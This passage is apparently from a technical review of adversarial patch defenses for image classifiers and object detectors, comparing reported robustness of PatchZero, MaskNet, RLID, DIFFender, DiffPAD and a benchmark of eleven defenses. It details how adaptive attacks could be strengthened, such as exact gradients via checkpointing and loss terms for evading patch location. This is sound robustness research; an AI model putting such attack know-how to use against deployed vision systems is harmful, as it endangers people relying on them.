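Xu and colleagues trained PatchZero's detector in two stages. They trained it on static patches until it could recognize them, then switched to BPDA patches, optimizing new ones at every training step against the detector's latest weights. Starting with BPDA patches would not have worked well, because an untrained detector gives the attacker essentially random gradients.

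Training on static patches exposes a detector to only one style. The adaptive patches began in that style and became finer and more colorful as the attacker optimized them to avoid detection. Training on each new version removes the weakness it exploits, so the attacker has to find another. Xu and colleagues found that this process settled down, and the attacker didn't keep winning every round. They don't report how a detector with only the first stage of training performs under the adaptive attack, so the size of the benefit from later training is unknown.

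Chiang, Chan and Wu built their own defense, Adversarial Pixel Masking, on the same principle. Their MaskNet multiplies each pixel by a number between 0 and 1, so a mask can dim a pixel without removing it. If $g_\xi$ is the MaskNet with weights $\xi$, and $x_p$ is image $x$ with patch $p$, training solves

$$\min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{p}\,L\big(f(x_p\odot g_\xi(x_p)),\,y\big)\Big]$$

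In the inner maximization, the attacker searches for the most damaging patch, and the outer minimization adjusts the MaskNet to withstand it. The mask has no threshold, so the attacker can use its exact gradient instead of approximating it with BPDA. On INRIA, a 100-step attack reduced the undefended detector to 0 mAP, while the defended detector scored 88.3 mAP.

Training the object detector itself on patches is the more direct approach. *PBCAT* (2025) says adversarial training is widely recognized as effective against adaptive attacks, but that extending the existing patch-based methods to object detectors would take too much computation. When Chiang, Chan and Wu retrained a detector on 50-step attacks, it scored 97.4 against attacks of that length but only 56.8 against 300-step attacks. A MaskNet also trained on 50-step attacks went from 87.4 to 84.4 over the same change.

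### What such training may leave out

The formula is defined over the worst possible patch, but in practice the defender trains on whatever patch a particular attack finds in a limited number of steps. The retrained object detector had learned to handle little beyond 50-step patches. MaskNet avoided that problem, but its results depended on the training attacks in a different way.

On INRIA, the system scored 87.8 mAP on clean images, 90.1 under a 10-step attack and 92.2 when each person carried a square of random noise. An attack shouldn't improve the result. The patches probably revealed where the people were, since the attack put one on the middle of every person and none anywhere else. Chiang, Chan and Wu suspect this of the retrained object detector. Masking leaves a black square in the middle of every person, which is also a clue, although they think their own defense is immune because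 a masked patch is all zeros.

Another of their experiments supports this explanation. In the INRIA test they had trained the object detector's weights along with the MaskNet, so the detector could learn what a black square means. When they kept the detector's weights fixed, noise squares raised the score only from 83.0 to 84.7, and a 30-step attack lowered it to 82.0.

Changing the placement removed the advantage. The system scored 88.6 under a 50-step attack with patches like those in training. It scored 81.7 with the patches lower on the body, 82.5 with smaller patches, 82.3 with larger ones and 81.0 with a different shape. These are still good scores, and they are probably better evidence of how well MaskNet finds patches. They also come from white-box attacks, whereas the printed patch that Chiang, Chan and Wu tried on a street was optimized to fool the undefended detector. For that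 test, they report only that the defense worked in most cases.

PatchZero's accuracy similarly depends on the type of attack. When Xu and colleagues trained its detector on Masked AutoPGD patches, accuracy on ImageNet was 81.13% under that attack but only 66.97% under Masked CW. When they trained it on Masked CW patches, accuracy was 77.41% under Masked CW and more than 80% under the other two attacks. They suggest that CW patches are subtler, so a detector that can find them can also find more conspicuous ones.

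The PatchZero paper describes the losses on unfamiliar attacks as small, which seems generous for a drop of 14 points. All the attacks in this comparison were also static. Masked CW does the least damage to an undefended classifier but is the hardest for PatchZero to detect, and it is the only attack without a reported adaptive result on ImageNet.

### An outside attack compared with the defenders' own

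It is easy to believe defenders who report breaking their own defense, but harder to interpret their failed attacks. One paper includes both a defender's attack and an outsider's attack on the same system.

Feng, Jha and Prakash (2022), in *Constraining the Attack Space of Machine Learning Models with Distribution Clamping Preprocessing*, filter images with three rules. The first uses the discrete cosine transform (DCT), which separates coarse from fine detail, to find and black out a large, roughly rectangular area full of fine detail. It also uses a depth map to avoid blacking out the edges of real objects. The second rule blacks out pixels surrounded by many different strong hues, and the third replaces colors that rarely occur in the training images. Feng and colleagues tested the filter on 165 images from CARLA, a driving simulator.

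The authors' own adaptive attack, called "clamping", draws a cross of uniform color through the middle of the patch, which breaks its fine detail into four smaller areas. After every step, it also limits color strength and replaces rare colors. The other attack came from Mike Tan and the evaluation team of GARD, the US defense research program that funded the work. It uses a white cross and makes the rest of the patch gray. The undefended detector scored 44.67% mAP on clean images and 19.33% under the static attack.

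| Active rules | Static attack | Clamping attack | Grayscale attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine detail only | 33.67% | 18.33% | 31.33% |
| Fine detail and hue | 44.33% | 44.67% | 36.67% |
| All three | 44.33% | 43.33% | 38.00% |

(With only the first rule active, color doesn't matter, so the grayscale attack kept the white cross but used color elsewhere, and the clamping attack left the colors alone.)

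With all three rules active, Feng and colleagues' own attack lowered the score by 1.34 points from its clean value, while the attack by outside researchers lowered it by 6.67. Reporting only their own attack would have made the filter look much stronger.

The middle row shows that the clamping attack itself was weak, not only that it was limited in the patches it could make. Gray pixels have no color to limit, and white is one of the colors permitted for the cross, so the clamping attack could have produced any patch that the grayscale attack produced. Yet under the clamping attack the score was exactly the same as on clean images, so its search failed to find patches that a simpler search found. In the top row, where it didn't have to correct the colors after each step, the same attack did more damage than either of the others and made the first rule useless.

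Feng and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist. They suggest turning the rules into loss terms, instead of correcting the patch after each step, and running the attack for more than 100 steps.

The test also covers only one kind of harm, false detections. Without a defense, the static attack raised the number of false boxes from 0.81 to 7.2 per image, but the detector still found 51.64% of the real objects, compared with 52.74% before the attack. Because the patches hid almost nothing, these results don't show how the filter would handle an attack that hides objects.

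Feng and colleagues later rewrote the paper as *Defending Object Detectors against Patch Attacks with Out-of-Distribution Smoothing*. The new version addresses learned patch detectors and presents an attack that optimizes the patch against the patch detector and the protected model together. Feng and colleagues test the attack on SAC and PatchZero and claim to break existing defenses. The designers of both systems had already trained them on patches optimized to evade detection. If the attack works, that training covered only some of the patches that an attacker who knows the patch detector could use.

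## Purification defenses: the authors' own tests and what they leave open

A defense that blanks out a patch also loses whatever the patch covered, such as the digits on a speed limit sign. Purification defenses try to avoid this by locating the suspected patch, filling the area with content that fits the surroundings, and passing the result to the model. In this section, a white-box attacker knows the model and every network in the defense, but not the random numbers the defense will draw.

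If the repainting uses only pixels outside the mask, a fully masked patch can influence the result only by changing the mask, as with PatchZero. The attacker's main target is therefore the part of the defense that locates the patch, however good the repainting is. An adaptive test with no gradient through that part omits the most promising attack.

### RLID

*Defending Adversarial Patches via Joint Region Localizing and Inpainting* (Chen and Wei, 2023) describes RLID, a defense for traffic sign recognition. One branch of its network searches for the patch's outline, and another searches for an area where the network's internal features are abnormally large. A third part repaints the area and is trained with a loss that compares the result with the clean image, both pixel by pixel and in the features of a VGG19 classifier.

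Under a static attack with patches covering 5% of the image, a ResNet-50 classifier scored 92.88% when RLID repainted the located area and 73.88% when it filled the area with black instead.

For the adaptive test, Chen and Wei combined BPDA with two patch attacks, AdvP (Brown and colleagues) and LaVAN (Karmon and colleagues). The table gives accuracy on 800 photographs of German traffic signs, again with 5% patches.

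| Attack | No defense | Digital Watermarking | LGS | RLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvP, static, universal | 45.12% | 80.25% | 83.63% | 92.88% |
| AdvP, static, one patch per image | 2.38% | 79.88% | 82.38% | 91.25% |
| AdvP with BPDA | 4.38% | 5.00% | 77.37% | 89.38% |
| LaVAN, static, universal | 50.75% | 80.13% | 85.25% | 92.88% |
| LaVAN, static, one patch per image | 2.63% | 67.88% | 85.25% | 89.13% |
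| LaVAN with BPDA | 8.75% | 15.00% | 68.50% | 88.00% |

Chen and Wei compare the BPDA results with those for universal patches and conclude that RLID loses only about three points. But BPDA changes nothing when there is no defense, and the undefended classifier still drops from 45.12% to 4.38% in the same comparison. The two attacks must therefore differ in some other way, and judging from this drop, the BPDA patches seem to have been made for single images. Compared with its results on static single-image patches, RLID loses only 1.9 and 1.1 points under BPDA.

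Such a small loss could mean RLID is very strong or BPDA added almost nothing to the attack. The LGS column suggests the second. LGS keeps 77.37% and 68.50%, although Chiang and colleagues had reduced it to 14% or less on another classifier by differentiating through the smoothing step. The images and the attacker's goals differed, but an attack that leaves LGS this strong is probably far from the best available.

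Chen and Wei don't say which differentiable approximation their BPDA attack used or how many steps it took. They may not have needed an approximation. RLID is a feed-forward network whose mask comes from a smooth sigmoid function, so an attacker could probably use exact gradients through most of it. It also has no random step that would require averaging gradients.

An attack using the exact gradient would also exploit RLID's repainting step, which gives the patch a second way to influence the model. Repainting starts from features of the whole attacked image, including the patch, and rescales them to match the mean and spread of a surrounding ring. A feature far above the patch's average ends up far above the ring's average, so the patch's pattern can survive in weaker form.

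Chen and Wei also report that RLID becomes much less effective if the patch has smoother edges than those in training or a very different shape. An attacker who knows this could soften the border, as others had already done to evade LGS, but Chen and Wei's adaptive test doesn't include such a patch. They also tested RLID on YOLOv4, an object detector, and it raised mAP from 0.18–0.25 to 0.44–0.51, compared with 0.89 on clean images. That test used 50 images and only static attacks.

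### DIFFender

A diffusion model is a network trained to remove noise from images. To make training examples, its designers mix a clean image $x_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$:

$$x_t=\sqrt{a_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-a_t}\,\epsilon$$

For example, when $a_t=0.64$, the mixture is 0.8 times the image plus 0.6 times the noise. The network learns to estimate the noise, and it can turn a noisy image back into a plausible clean one by subtracting a little of that noise at a time.

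DiffPure, the best-known defense of this kind, adds noise to the input and then denoises it. The noise masks a faint perturbation, but a patch is a much stronger signal, and enough noise to erase it would also erase the rest of the image. In *DIFFender*, Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) tested DiffPure on Inception v3 with BPDA patches, and accuracy was 10.4% under AdvP and 15.3% under LaVAN.

They noticed, however, that diffusion restores the area outside a patch well and the patch itself badly, with results that vary from one attempt to the next. DIFFender uses these differences to locate the patch:

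1. Add noise to the image and have the diffusion model predict the clean image in a single step, which gives a blurry result.
2. Do this several times with fresh noise, and average the differences between pairs of predictions (three pairs by default).
3. Mark the areas where the average difference exceeds a threshold.
4. Repaint the marked areas with a diffusion model built for filling in missing parts of pictures.

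Text prompts guide the models in both locating and repainting. The prompts can be ordinary words ("adversarial" for locating and "clean" for repainting) or sets of numbers that the defender tunes on eight attacked images.

The adaptive attack ran for 100 steps on 256 images. It used BPDA, treating the threshold as the identity function when computing gradients, and averaged over the defense's random draws. Kang and colleagues don't give the number of draws in the main text, or say whether the gradient also passed through the repainting. The AdvP patches were 50 pixels wide and the LaVAN patches 30. The table also includes Swin-S, a classifier with a newer design.

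| Defense | Inception v3, AdvP | Inception v3, LaVAN | Swin-S, AdvP | Swin-S, LaVAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LGS | 55.4% | 50.3% | 65.6% | 59.7% |
| DIFFender, no prompts | 60.7% | 32.8% | 52.2% | 32.0% |
| DIFFender, written prompts | 67.1% | 48.7% | 80.0% | 53.4% |
| DIFFender, tuned prompts | 81.5% | 70.0% | 89.8% | 83.5% |

Kang and colleagues attribute DIFFender's strength partly to the randomness of diffusion, but their table gives limited support for this. All three versions of DIFFender add random noise and use diffusion models, yet under LaVAN the version without prompts does worse than LGS, which isn't random. Since the prompts account for most of the difference in accuracy, DIFFender's performance seems to depend mainly on how well it locates and repaints the patch.

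The larger patch seems easier to stop, as in PatchZero's video test: accuracy is higher under AdvP than under LaVAN, even though AdvP's patch covers nearly three times the area. DIFFender's 81.5% therefore probably overstates the accuracy it would keep against a good 50-pixel attack.

The LGS row is again a check on the attack's strength. Chiang and colleagues had left LGS with 5% accuracy on Inception v3 using patches about the same size as the AdvP patches here, whereas Kang and colleagues left it with 55.4%. Kang and colleagues attacked DIFFender more carefully than LGS, so they may have overestimated its robustness by less.

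A stronger test would have been feasible. Kang and colleagues tuned the prompts by passing gradients through the entire DIFFender pipeline. An attacker could compute gradients for the patch pixels in much the same way, and the locating step needs only one denoising step per prediction.

### DiffPAD

*DiffPAD* (Fu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) also uses one diffusion model to locate and repaint the patch, but without prompts. It first shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height, then uses the model to restore the lost detail. The model restores fine patterns inside a patch poorly, so the defense estimates the patch's size by comparing the restored image with the original. It then slides a square of that size over the image, finds the position with the largest number of poorly restored pixels, and repaints that square.

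At each step of the repainting, DiffPAD combines the observed image $y$ with the diffusion model's current guess $\hat x$:

$$\tilde x=\frac{K\odot y+\eta\,\hat x}{K+\eta}$$

Here $K$ is 1 outside the square and 0 inside, and $\eta$ is a positive number that depends on the step. Suppose $\eta=0.01$, the observed pixel is 0.8 and the guess is 0.5. Outside the square, the formula gives about 0.797, almost the observed value. Inside, it gives the guess, 0.5, which removes the patch's pixel value entirely.

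The estimate of the patch's size comes from a theorem. If $|A|$ is the patch's area and $\varepsilon$ limits how strongly it changes the image, then with high probability

$$\lVert\hat x-x\rVert\le 2\varepsilon|A|+c$$

where $\hat x$ is now the restored version of the attacked image $x$, and $c$ doesn't depend on the patch. Fu and colleagues found a roughly linear relation between restoration error and the best threshold for measuring the patch's area, using AdvP and LaVAN patches. But the theorem only gives an upper limit on the error. It permits a large patch with a small error, which is what an attacker would want, because DiffPAD treats any image whose error is below a fixed value as clean and leaves it alone.

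Under static attacks, DiffPAD raised the accuracy of ConvNeXt, a recent classifier, from 4.7% to 82.3% against AdvP and from 3.9% to 82.2% against LaVAN. Masking the located square without repainting it still gave 80.7% and 80.1% respectively, so repainting contributed much less than it did in RLID.

Fu and colleagues tested DiffPAD against an adaptive attack using BPDA on 512 images that Inception v3 classified correctly. DiffPAD scored 94.1% on clean images, 90.0% under AdvP and 88.3% under LaVAN. The adaptive attack ran for 100 steps, compared with 500 for the static attacks, and Fu and colleagues mention no averaging over random draws.

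Their stand-in assumes that the defense's output equals the clean input. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) justifies using BPDA on such defenses with a similar assumption, that purification brings an adversarial image close to clean data. For DiffPAD, the assumption holds best when the defense has found and replaced the patch. The attacker then gets the classifier's gradient at the repainted pixels and applies it to patch pixels that no longer reach the classifier, so BPDA can fail for the same reason as against a mask. The attack has no term that would make the patch harder to locate.

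An attacker could add the restoration error to the loss. This would favor coarse patterns that survive shrinking, and once the error was low enough, DiffPAD would treat the patch as part of a clean image. An adaptive test needs to determine whether such a patch could still fool the classifier.

Fu and colleagues also compare DiffPAD with DIFFender, which scored 71.9% under LaVAN, but they took that figure, and those for the other competing defenses, from the DIFFender team's tests. Because a different team attacked each defense, DiffPAD's 16.4-point lead may partly reflect how hard each team attacked.

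### The memory cost of an exact gradient

Researchers have often used BPDA against diffusion defenses because computing an exact gradient takes a lot of memory. Backpropagation needs the intermediate values from every layer, and a diffusion model runs its network again at each denoising step. DiffPAD runs its network 20 times to locate the patch and 20 times to repaint it. If each run produced 5 GB of intermediate values, a direct calculation would need to store 200 GB.

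Checkpointing avoids most of this storage. The attacker saves only the image after each step, then works backward, rerunning one step at a time to recover its intermediate values. Forty color images of 256 by 256 pixels take about 31 MB at 32-bit precision, so in this example the attacker needs little more than 5 GB at once. Every step runs twice, but the gradient is still exact apart from rounding.

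Other methods use less memory but produce less accurate gradients. The adjoint method solves a second equation backward in time, and numerical errors can spoil the result. A surrogate process removes the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so the attacker can differentiate through all of them. BPDA skips the diffusion model in the backward pass.

Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, measured how much these choices matter. They tested defenses on CIFAR-10 against faint perturbations of the whole image that changed each pixel by at most 8/255 of its range. Their attack used direct gradients where memory allowed and surrogate gradients otherwise. For the three diffusion defenses in the table, it also averaged over random draws.

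| Defense | Accuracy with BPDA | Accuracy with direct or surrogate gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DiffPure | 81.45% | 46.84% |
| GDMP | 75.59% | 24.06% |
| ADP | 66.91% | 33.48% |
| DISCO (not a diffusion model) | 47.18% | 0.00% |

DiffPure's original evaluation used the adjoint method, which left 74.38% accuracy in the same test. That attack overstated DiffPure's accuracy by more than 27 points, even though it took the diffusion process into account. Lee and Kim advise attackers to differentiate through the full defense where possible, and to use the surrogate process rather than the adjoint method when there isn't enough memory to do so.

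Later work found weaknesses in the improved attacks too. According to *ADBM* (2024), the surrogate attack still lacked the full gradient, and an earlier attack with checkpointing used too few steps or too few random draws. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) computes exact gradients with checkpointing and averages them, and calls many previous assessments potentially unreliable.

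Checkpointing can still be implemented incorrectly. In *DiffBreak*, Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024) found errors in earlier attack code, including small rounding differences that made the backward pass use the wrong time steps. The earlier code also mishandled defenses that start from pure noise and use the input only to guide the denoising. It left out the gradient through that guidance, which is the only connection between the input and the output. An attack on DiffPAD that ignores how the patch affects the mask similarly leaves out part of the gradient.

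### Randomness and repeated attempts

Fu and colleagues suggest that the extra randomness from more diffusion steps helps against adaptive attacks. Attackers usually handle randomness by averaging over random draws, and Lee and Kim averaged 20 draws at each of 200 attack steps when they tested different purifier settings. *DiffAttack* (2023) nevertheless lists randomness, along with memory use and vanishing or exploding gradients, among the reasons a standard set of attacks fails against diffusion purification.

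Wang, Fu and colleagues argue in *DiffHammer* that averaging gradients over random draws can itself stall an attack. Suppose brightening a pixel helps the attacker on half of the draws and darkening it helps on the other half. The average gradient is zero, so the attacker makes no progress, although choosing either direction would succeed about half the time. Their attack looks for the largest group of draws on which the same perturbation works and gives the rest less weight.

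To save computation, the attack finds the classifier's gradient at each of ten purified images, then combines these gradients and passes the result back through only one of the ten purifications. This takes about a tenth as long as using all ten, and average accuracy after the attack was at most 3.5 points higher. When the attack left out the purifier's gradient, as identity BPDA does, accuracy was 27 to 41 points higher. The attack therefore keeps most of its strength as long as the gradient passes through at least one purification.

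They also count success in two ways. Each fresh random draw gives an attacker another chance, so a perturbation that works 20% of the time has about an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent attempts. In the table, "average" is the accuracy over ten draws, and "all ten" is the share of images that the classifier got right every time. Both figures are for DiffPure on CIFAR-10 with the same 8/255 limit.

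| Attack | Average | All ten |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.98% | 76.56% |
| BPDA | 70.74% | 36.72% |
| Full gradient, averaged over draws | 52.73% | 31.05% |
| DiffHammer | 42.54% | 22.66% |

In the first row, DiffPure mislabels nearly a quarter of clean images at least once in ten draws, so the attack accounts for only part of the drop in the last column.

Kassis and colleagues disagree about the cause. They argue that ordinary attacks with accurate gradients can steer the diffusion model itself toward harmful outputs, and that special methods such as DiffAttack and DiffHammer hinder this. They averaged up to 128 draws on CIFAR-10, and report that accuracy fell below 17.19% when an attacker could try several draws. A majority vote over several purified copies helped the defense somewhat, but perturbations made of coarse patterns still reduced accuracy to about 0%.

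The two groups disagree about which attack is strongest. Both found that earlier tests had greatly overstated how robust diffusion purification was, and that randomness did not protect it.

### What carries over to patches

These re-evaluations concern a different threat model, in which the attacker makes faint changes to the whole image. The defenses also work differently. DiffPure denoises every pixel and leaves the attacker a direct path to the output, while DIFFender and DiffPAD try to remove the patch, and a patch they locate completely may have no influence left. DiffPure's fall to 46.84% therefore doesn't imply that DiffPAD's 88.3% would fall by a similar amount.

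The tests on whole images do weaken BPDA as evidence, because they show that it can miss most of a diffusion defense's weakness. The designers of RLID, DIFFender and DiffPAD all relied on BPDA. A comparable test for patches would pass gradients through both the locating and repainting steps, average over enough random draws, and include a loss term for evading detection. It should also optimize the patch's position instead of choosing it at random.

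Computation time is still an obstacle. Fu and colleagues report that DiffPAD takes an average of 2.45 seconds to process one image. An attack with 200 steps and 20 draws per step has to purify each image 4,000 times, which takes about 2.7 hours, not counting gradient computation. Processing 512 images one after another would take 58 days, but 50 images would take less than six. If the attack broke half of a random sample of 50, that would cast serious doubt on an accuracy of 88.3%.

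## One benchmark for eleven defenses

Researchers have tested patch defenses with different models, patch sizes, placements and attacks, so nobody can rank the defenses by comparing published scores. For example, LGS kept 3% accuracy in one adaptive test and 77% in another. Zheng and colleagues ran the same tests on nine empirical and two certified defenses, using the single task of detecting people in photographs.

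The benchmark uses 13 attack methods and 11 object detectors. Eight of the methods ran against every detector and the other five against one or two, which gave 94 universal patches. Pasting each patch into 1,000 photographs from INRIA and COCO produced 94,000 images. Three of the eight methods used on every detector are versions of one attack, T-SEA, with different optimizers, and two more come from another single paper, so the attacks are less varied than 13 unrelated methods would be.

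In the static tests, the attacker knows the object detector but not the defense. In the adaptive tests, the attacker also knows the defense's design and parameters.

### Three more ways to find a patch

Six of the nine empirical defenses have come up already: SAC, PAD, Jedi, NutNet, LGS and DIFFender. The other three are Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard and Zmask.

Ad-YOLO adds a "patch" class to the YOLO object detector, so one network detects both people and patches. Zheng and colleagues converted its patch boxes into masks to compare it with the other defenses.

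Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *NAPGuard*, trained an object detector to find only patches, especially natural-looking ones that resemble a dog or a cartoon. They assumed that the harmful part of a patch lies mostly in its fine detail. During training, the network also sees a sharpened copy of each image,

$$G(x)=x-\nabla^2x$$

where $\nabla^2x$ measures how a pixel differs from its neighbors. With the usual four-neighbor version, a pixel of brightness 0.6 among neighbors at 0.5 becomes 1.0. A loss term rewards the network for extracting similar features from both copies. In use, NAPGuard blurs regions rich in coarse, natural content so that any patch stands out.

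Zmask looks inside the protected network. Rossolini, Nesti and colleagues (2022), in *Defending From Physically-Realizable Adversarial Attacks Through Internal Over-Activation Analysis*, rely on the observation that patches cause unusually large activations. For each feature $h$, they compute a z-score,

$$z=\frac{h-\mu}{\sigma}$$

using the mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ on clean images. If a feature averages 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a value of 5 has a z-score of 6. Zmask averages these scores over large windows and then smaller ones, so isolated peaks fade and compact regions remain. Early layers locate the region precisely but also react to ordinary objects. Deeper layers are better at telling patches from objects but give only a rough location. Zmask combines the two and masks the region if the over-activation is high enough.

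### Static results

The table gives the AP for people, averaged over the 11 object detectors. "Lowest" is the worst score for any combination of object detector and attack in the main comparison.

| Defense | No patch | Static patches, mean | Static patches, lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.70 | 30.74 | not reported |
| NutNet | 89.41 | 76.53 | 55.79 |
| PAD | 91.41 | 76.12 | 40.99 |
| NAPGuard | 92.68 | 75.94 | 46.93 |
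| LGS | 86.64 | 71.58 | 29.55 |
| Ad-YOLO | 92.69 | 63.12 | 26.59 |
| SAC | 92.70 | 60.88 | 20.62 |
| Jedi | 87.86 | 58.85 | 18.96 |
| Zmask | 90.99 | 56.71 | 6.43 |
| DIFFender | 86.55 | 56.23 | 11.98 |

LGS comes fourth, ahead of several much newer defenses, even though Chiang and colleagues had broken it on classifiers in 2020. A buyer who looked only at static scores would have no reason to avoid it. The benchmark tested a slightly modified LGS. Most recent attacks favor smooth patches, and Zheng and colleagues found that darkening the sharp edges no longer removed them, so they kept LGS's method of finding the patch but filled the area as the other defenses do.

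The scores for DIFFender and NAPGuard need similar caution. DIFFender's published code was incomplete, so the benchmark used a version with some parts rebuilt, which may have contributed to DIFFender's last place. NAPGuard had an advantage because it was trained on a collection called GAP. Seven of the eight attack methods in GAP also appear in the benchmark, and both collections take their photographs from the test sets of INRIA and COCO. PAD and NutNet had no such advantage, since neither learns from patches.

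The table's minimums evidently leave out two static patch attacks, AdvCloak and AdvTshirt, that produced far lower scores. SAC scored only 4.17 under AdvCloak, which was designed for clothing, and Ad-YOLO scored 8.19 under AdvTshirt.

Zheng and colleagues also tested an appearing attack on six object detectors, using photographs with no people in them. A lower AP is better for the defender in this test, because the detector should not report a person. PAD and NutNet reduced AP to zero on all six detectors, while Ad-YOLO raised it on five because it detected the patch as a person.

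### Attacks that know the defense

The papers for five of the defenses included an adaptive attack, which Zheng and colleagues repeated. They designed new attacks for the other four. They plotted the scores and described the outcomes in words.

| Defense | Adaptive attack | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | its designers' own | easily bypassed |
| NutNet | its designers' own | weakened more than DIFFender |
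| DIFFender | its designers' own | relatively robust |
| Zmask | its designers' own | relatively robust |
| Jedi | its designers' own | relatively robust |
| Ad-YOLO, NAPGuard | defense's output added to the loss | both weakened |
| LGS | smoothness term added to the loss | easier to bypass than Zmask or Jedi |
| PAD | patch constrained to match its surroundings | largely unaffected |

The result for SAC contradicts its designers' report that it withstood their attack. Zheng and colleagues don't explain the disagreement, but SAC's training data may be part of the reason. When they retrained SAC on their own patches, its static score under AdvCloak rose from 4.17 to 71.29, although AdvCloak was not in the training set. The original network apparently had trouble recognizing many patches even when they weren't designed to evade it.

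The attack on LGS could have been stronger. The benchmark's standard loss already includes a smoothness term, so the adaptive attack presumably just gives that term more weight. Chiang and colleagues had done better on classifiers by following the gradient through LGS.

"Relatively robust" means that a defense lost little, regardless of how well it protected the detector to begin with. DIFFender, Zmask and Jedi have the three lowest static scores, so their scores had less room to fall. If NutNet dropped 20 points and DIFFender dropped none, the two would still score about the same. PAD is the only defense that combined a high static score with a small loss.

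### Complexity and randomness

Zheng and colleagues attribute PAD's result to the complexity of its segmentation model, SAM, which makes gradients hard to use. They attribute DIFFender's result to the randomness of its diffusion model, which makes adaptive patches hard to train. Both explanations may well be right, but they concern how hard it is for an attacker to find an effective patch, so these tests can't distinguish real protection from gradient masking.

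There are specific reasons to suspect that the attack on PAD was weak. It used no gradient from SAM, which Zheng and colleagues consider untraceable. But SAM is a neural network, so an attacker could differentiate through much of it and use BPDA for the steps with hard thresholds, or train a surrogate for the whole defense. The attack instead optimized the patch to match its surroundings. If the patch was universal, like the others in the benchmark, it had to match the clothing of every person it was pasted on, which is nearly impossible. An attacker making a patch for one person in one outfit would have a much easier task.

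PAD also takes about 30 seconds per image, so an attack that makes 10,000 queries would take about three and a half days. That is a long time for an evaluator with nine defenses to test, but an attacker interested only in PAD might accept it.

The replicated attack accounted for randomness at least partly, because DIFFender's designers had already averaged it over random draws. But other researchers sharply lowered the scores of a related diffusion defense, DiffPure, with an attack that also averaged over random draws but computed better gradients. Until someone tests DIFFender with such an attack, its advantage over NutNet may mean only that NutNet is easier to attack properly.

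### Properties a patch may need

Zmask detects patches by their over-activation and Jedi by their high entropy. Zheng and colleagues make a stronger claim about these two defenses, arguing that a patch without these properties is inherently less effective. If so, even an attacker with a perfect optimizer would have to choose between a patch that gets detected and one that does little damage.

This claim is about patches, so an evaluator can test it without running the defense. Let $q(p)$ be the amount of the property in patch $p$, and let $\tau$ be the level at which the defense starts to mask. The question is how large the loss on the undefended model $f$ can get:

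$$\max_{p:\;q(p)\le\tau}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\big[J(f(A(x,p,l)),y)\big]$$

If the maximum is small, the property is necessary. The attacker can use ordinary gradients of $f$ because no defense hides them. For Jedi, the evaluator could restrict the search to patches with a few brightness levels.

Rossolini and colleagues ran an experiment close to this one. They made patches by minimizing

$$(1-\beta)\,L_{\text{OZ}}+\beta\,L_{\text{Adv}}$$

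where $L_{\text{OZ}}$ measures over-activation, $L_{\text{Adv}}$ falls as the patch does more damage, and $\beta$ sets the balance. They report a clear relation between over-activation and damage. But a low $\beta$ also gives damage little weight in the loss, so weaker patches at low $\beta$ are partly a product of the method. A better test would fix a ceiling on over-activation and then search for the most damaging patch under it.

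The search would also have to run long enough. The smooth patches that Chiang, Chan and Wu made against an undefended detector looked weak after 10 attack steps, but after 100 they did nearly as much damage as ordinary patches. Confirming the claim about entropy or over-activation would require showing that the damage levels off well before it becomes serious with several different optimizers, on several models, and for both single-image and universal patches.

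Zmask's designers deliberately made it differentiable, except for the final decision to mask. An attacker can therefore get a useful gradient from it more easily than from PAD, so a failed attack on Zmask is somewhat better evidence of robustness.

The static scores are less encouraging for Zmask. Its lowest score on RetinaNet, an object detector that Rossolini and colleagues used in their own experiments, was 24.81, slightly below the undefended average of 25.84. On DDETR, a transformer-based detector, its lowest was 6.43. Nobody had optimized those patches to avoid over-activation. Either some effective patches don't over-activate the network much, which would undercut the claim, or Zmask detected the over-activation and still failed to remove the patch, but the static scores don't show which.

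### Finding the patch is not the same as protecting the detector

Papers on patch defenses often report how accurately a defense locates the patch. The usual measure is intersection over union (IoU), the area shared by the mask and the patch divided by the total area covered by either. Zheng and colleagues found that IoU doesn't predict how well a defense protects against attacks. NAPGuard located patches best by a wide margin, but attacks succeeded least often against NutNet, which was only average at locating them.

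The same mismatch occurs within single attacks. Under TC-EGA, an attack that generates repeating textures, SAC had a higher IoU than PAD (31.84% versus 21.38%), but the AP for detecting people was 72.78 with PAD and only 58.75 with SAC.

IoU treats missed patch pixels and wrongly masked pixels alike, but they may affect the object detector differently. Suppose a patch has 1,000 pixels. A mask that covers 900 of them and nothing else has an IoU of 90%, but leaves 100 patch pixels in view. A mask that covers all 1,000 plus 3,000 pixels outside the patch has an IoU of only 25%, but hides the whole patch. The second mask is better for finding people if the extra area is wall or sky, but worse if it covers the person.

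The defenses located larger patches more accurately but protected the object detector less well against them, perhaps because masking a larger patch hides more of the person.

### Natural-looking patches

GNAP and DM-NAP use generative models to make patches that look like normal pictures, in this case of dogs. The table compares them with three ordinary attacks. The first column gives the AP with no defense, and the others give the change in AP when Zheng and colleagues added a defense.

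| Attack | No defense | SAC | Ad-YOLO | DIFFender | NAPGuard | NutNet | PAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T-SEA | 36.57 | +12.22 | +19.73 | +11.01 | +42.64 | +31.46 | +36.98 |
| AdvPatch | 33.89 | +18.48 | +23.45 | +17.70 | +40.47 | +38.43 | +34.47 |
| TC-EGA | 44.41 | +14.34 | +19.91 | +15.57 | +23.79 | +35.75 | +28.37 |
| GNAP | 73.48 | −0.01 | +2.00 | −5.97 | +7.78 | +7.02 | +9.67 |
| DM-NAP | 71.23 | +0.19 | +0.93 | +0.85 | +2.78 | +10.09 | +13.36 |

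The natural-looking patches are weak attacks, but most defenses barely help against them, partly because there is less loss to regain. If the clean average of 92.70 is roughly the ceiling, a defense can regain at most about 21 points under DM-NAP, compared with 56 under T-SEA. PAD regains a similar share of the loss under both attacks, about 62% under DM-NAP and 66% under T-SEA. NAPGuard regains 76% under T-SEA but only 13% under DM-NAP, even though it was designed for natural-looking patches and trained on a collection that includes DM-NAP.

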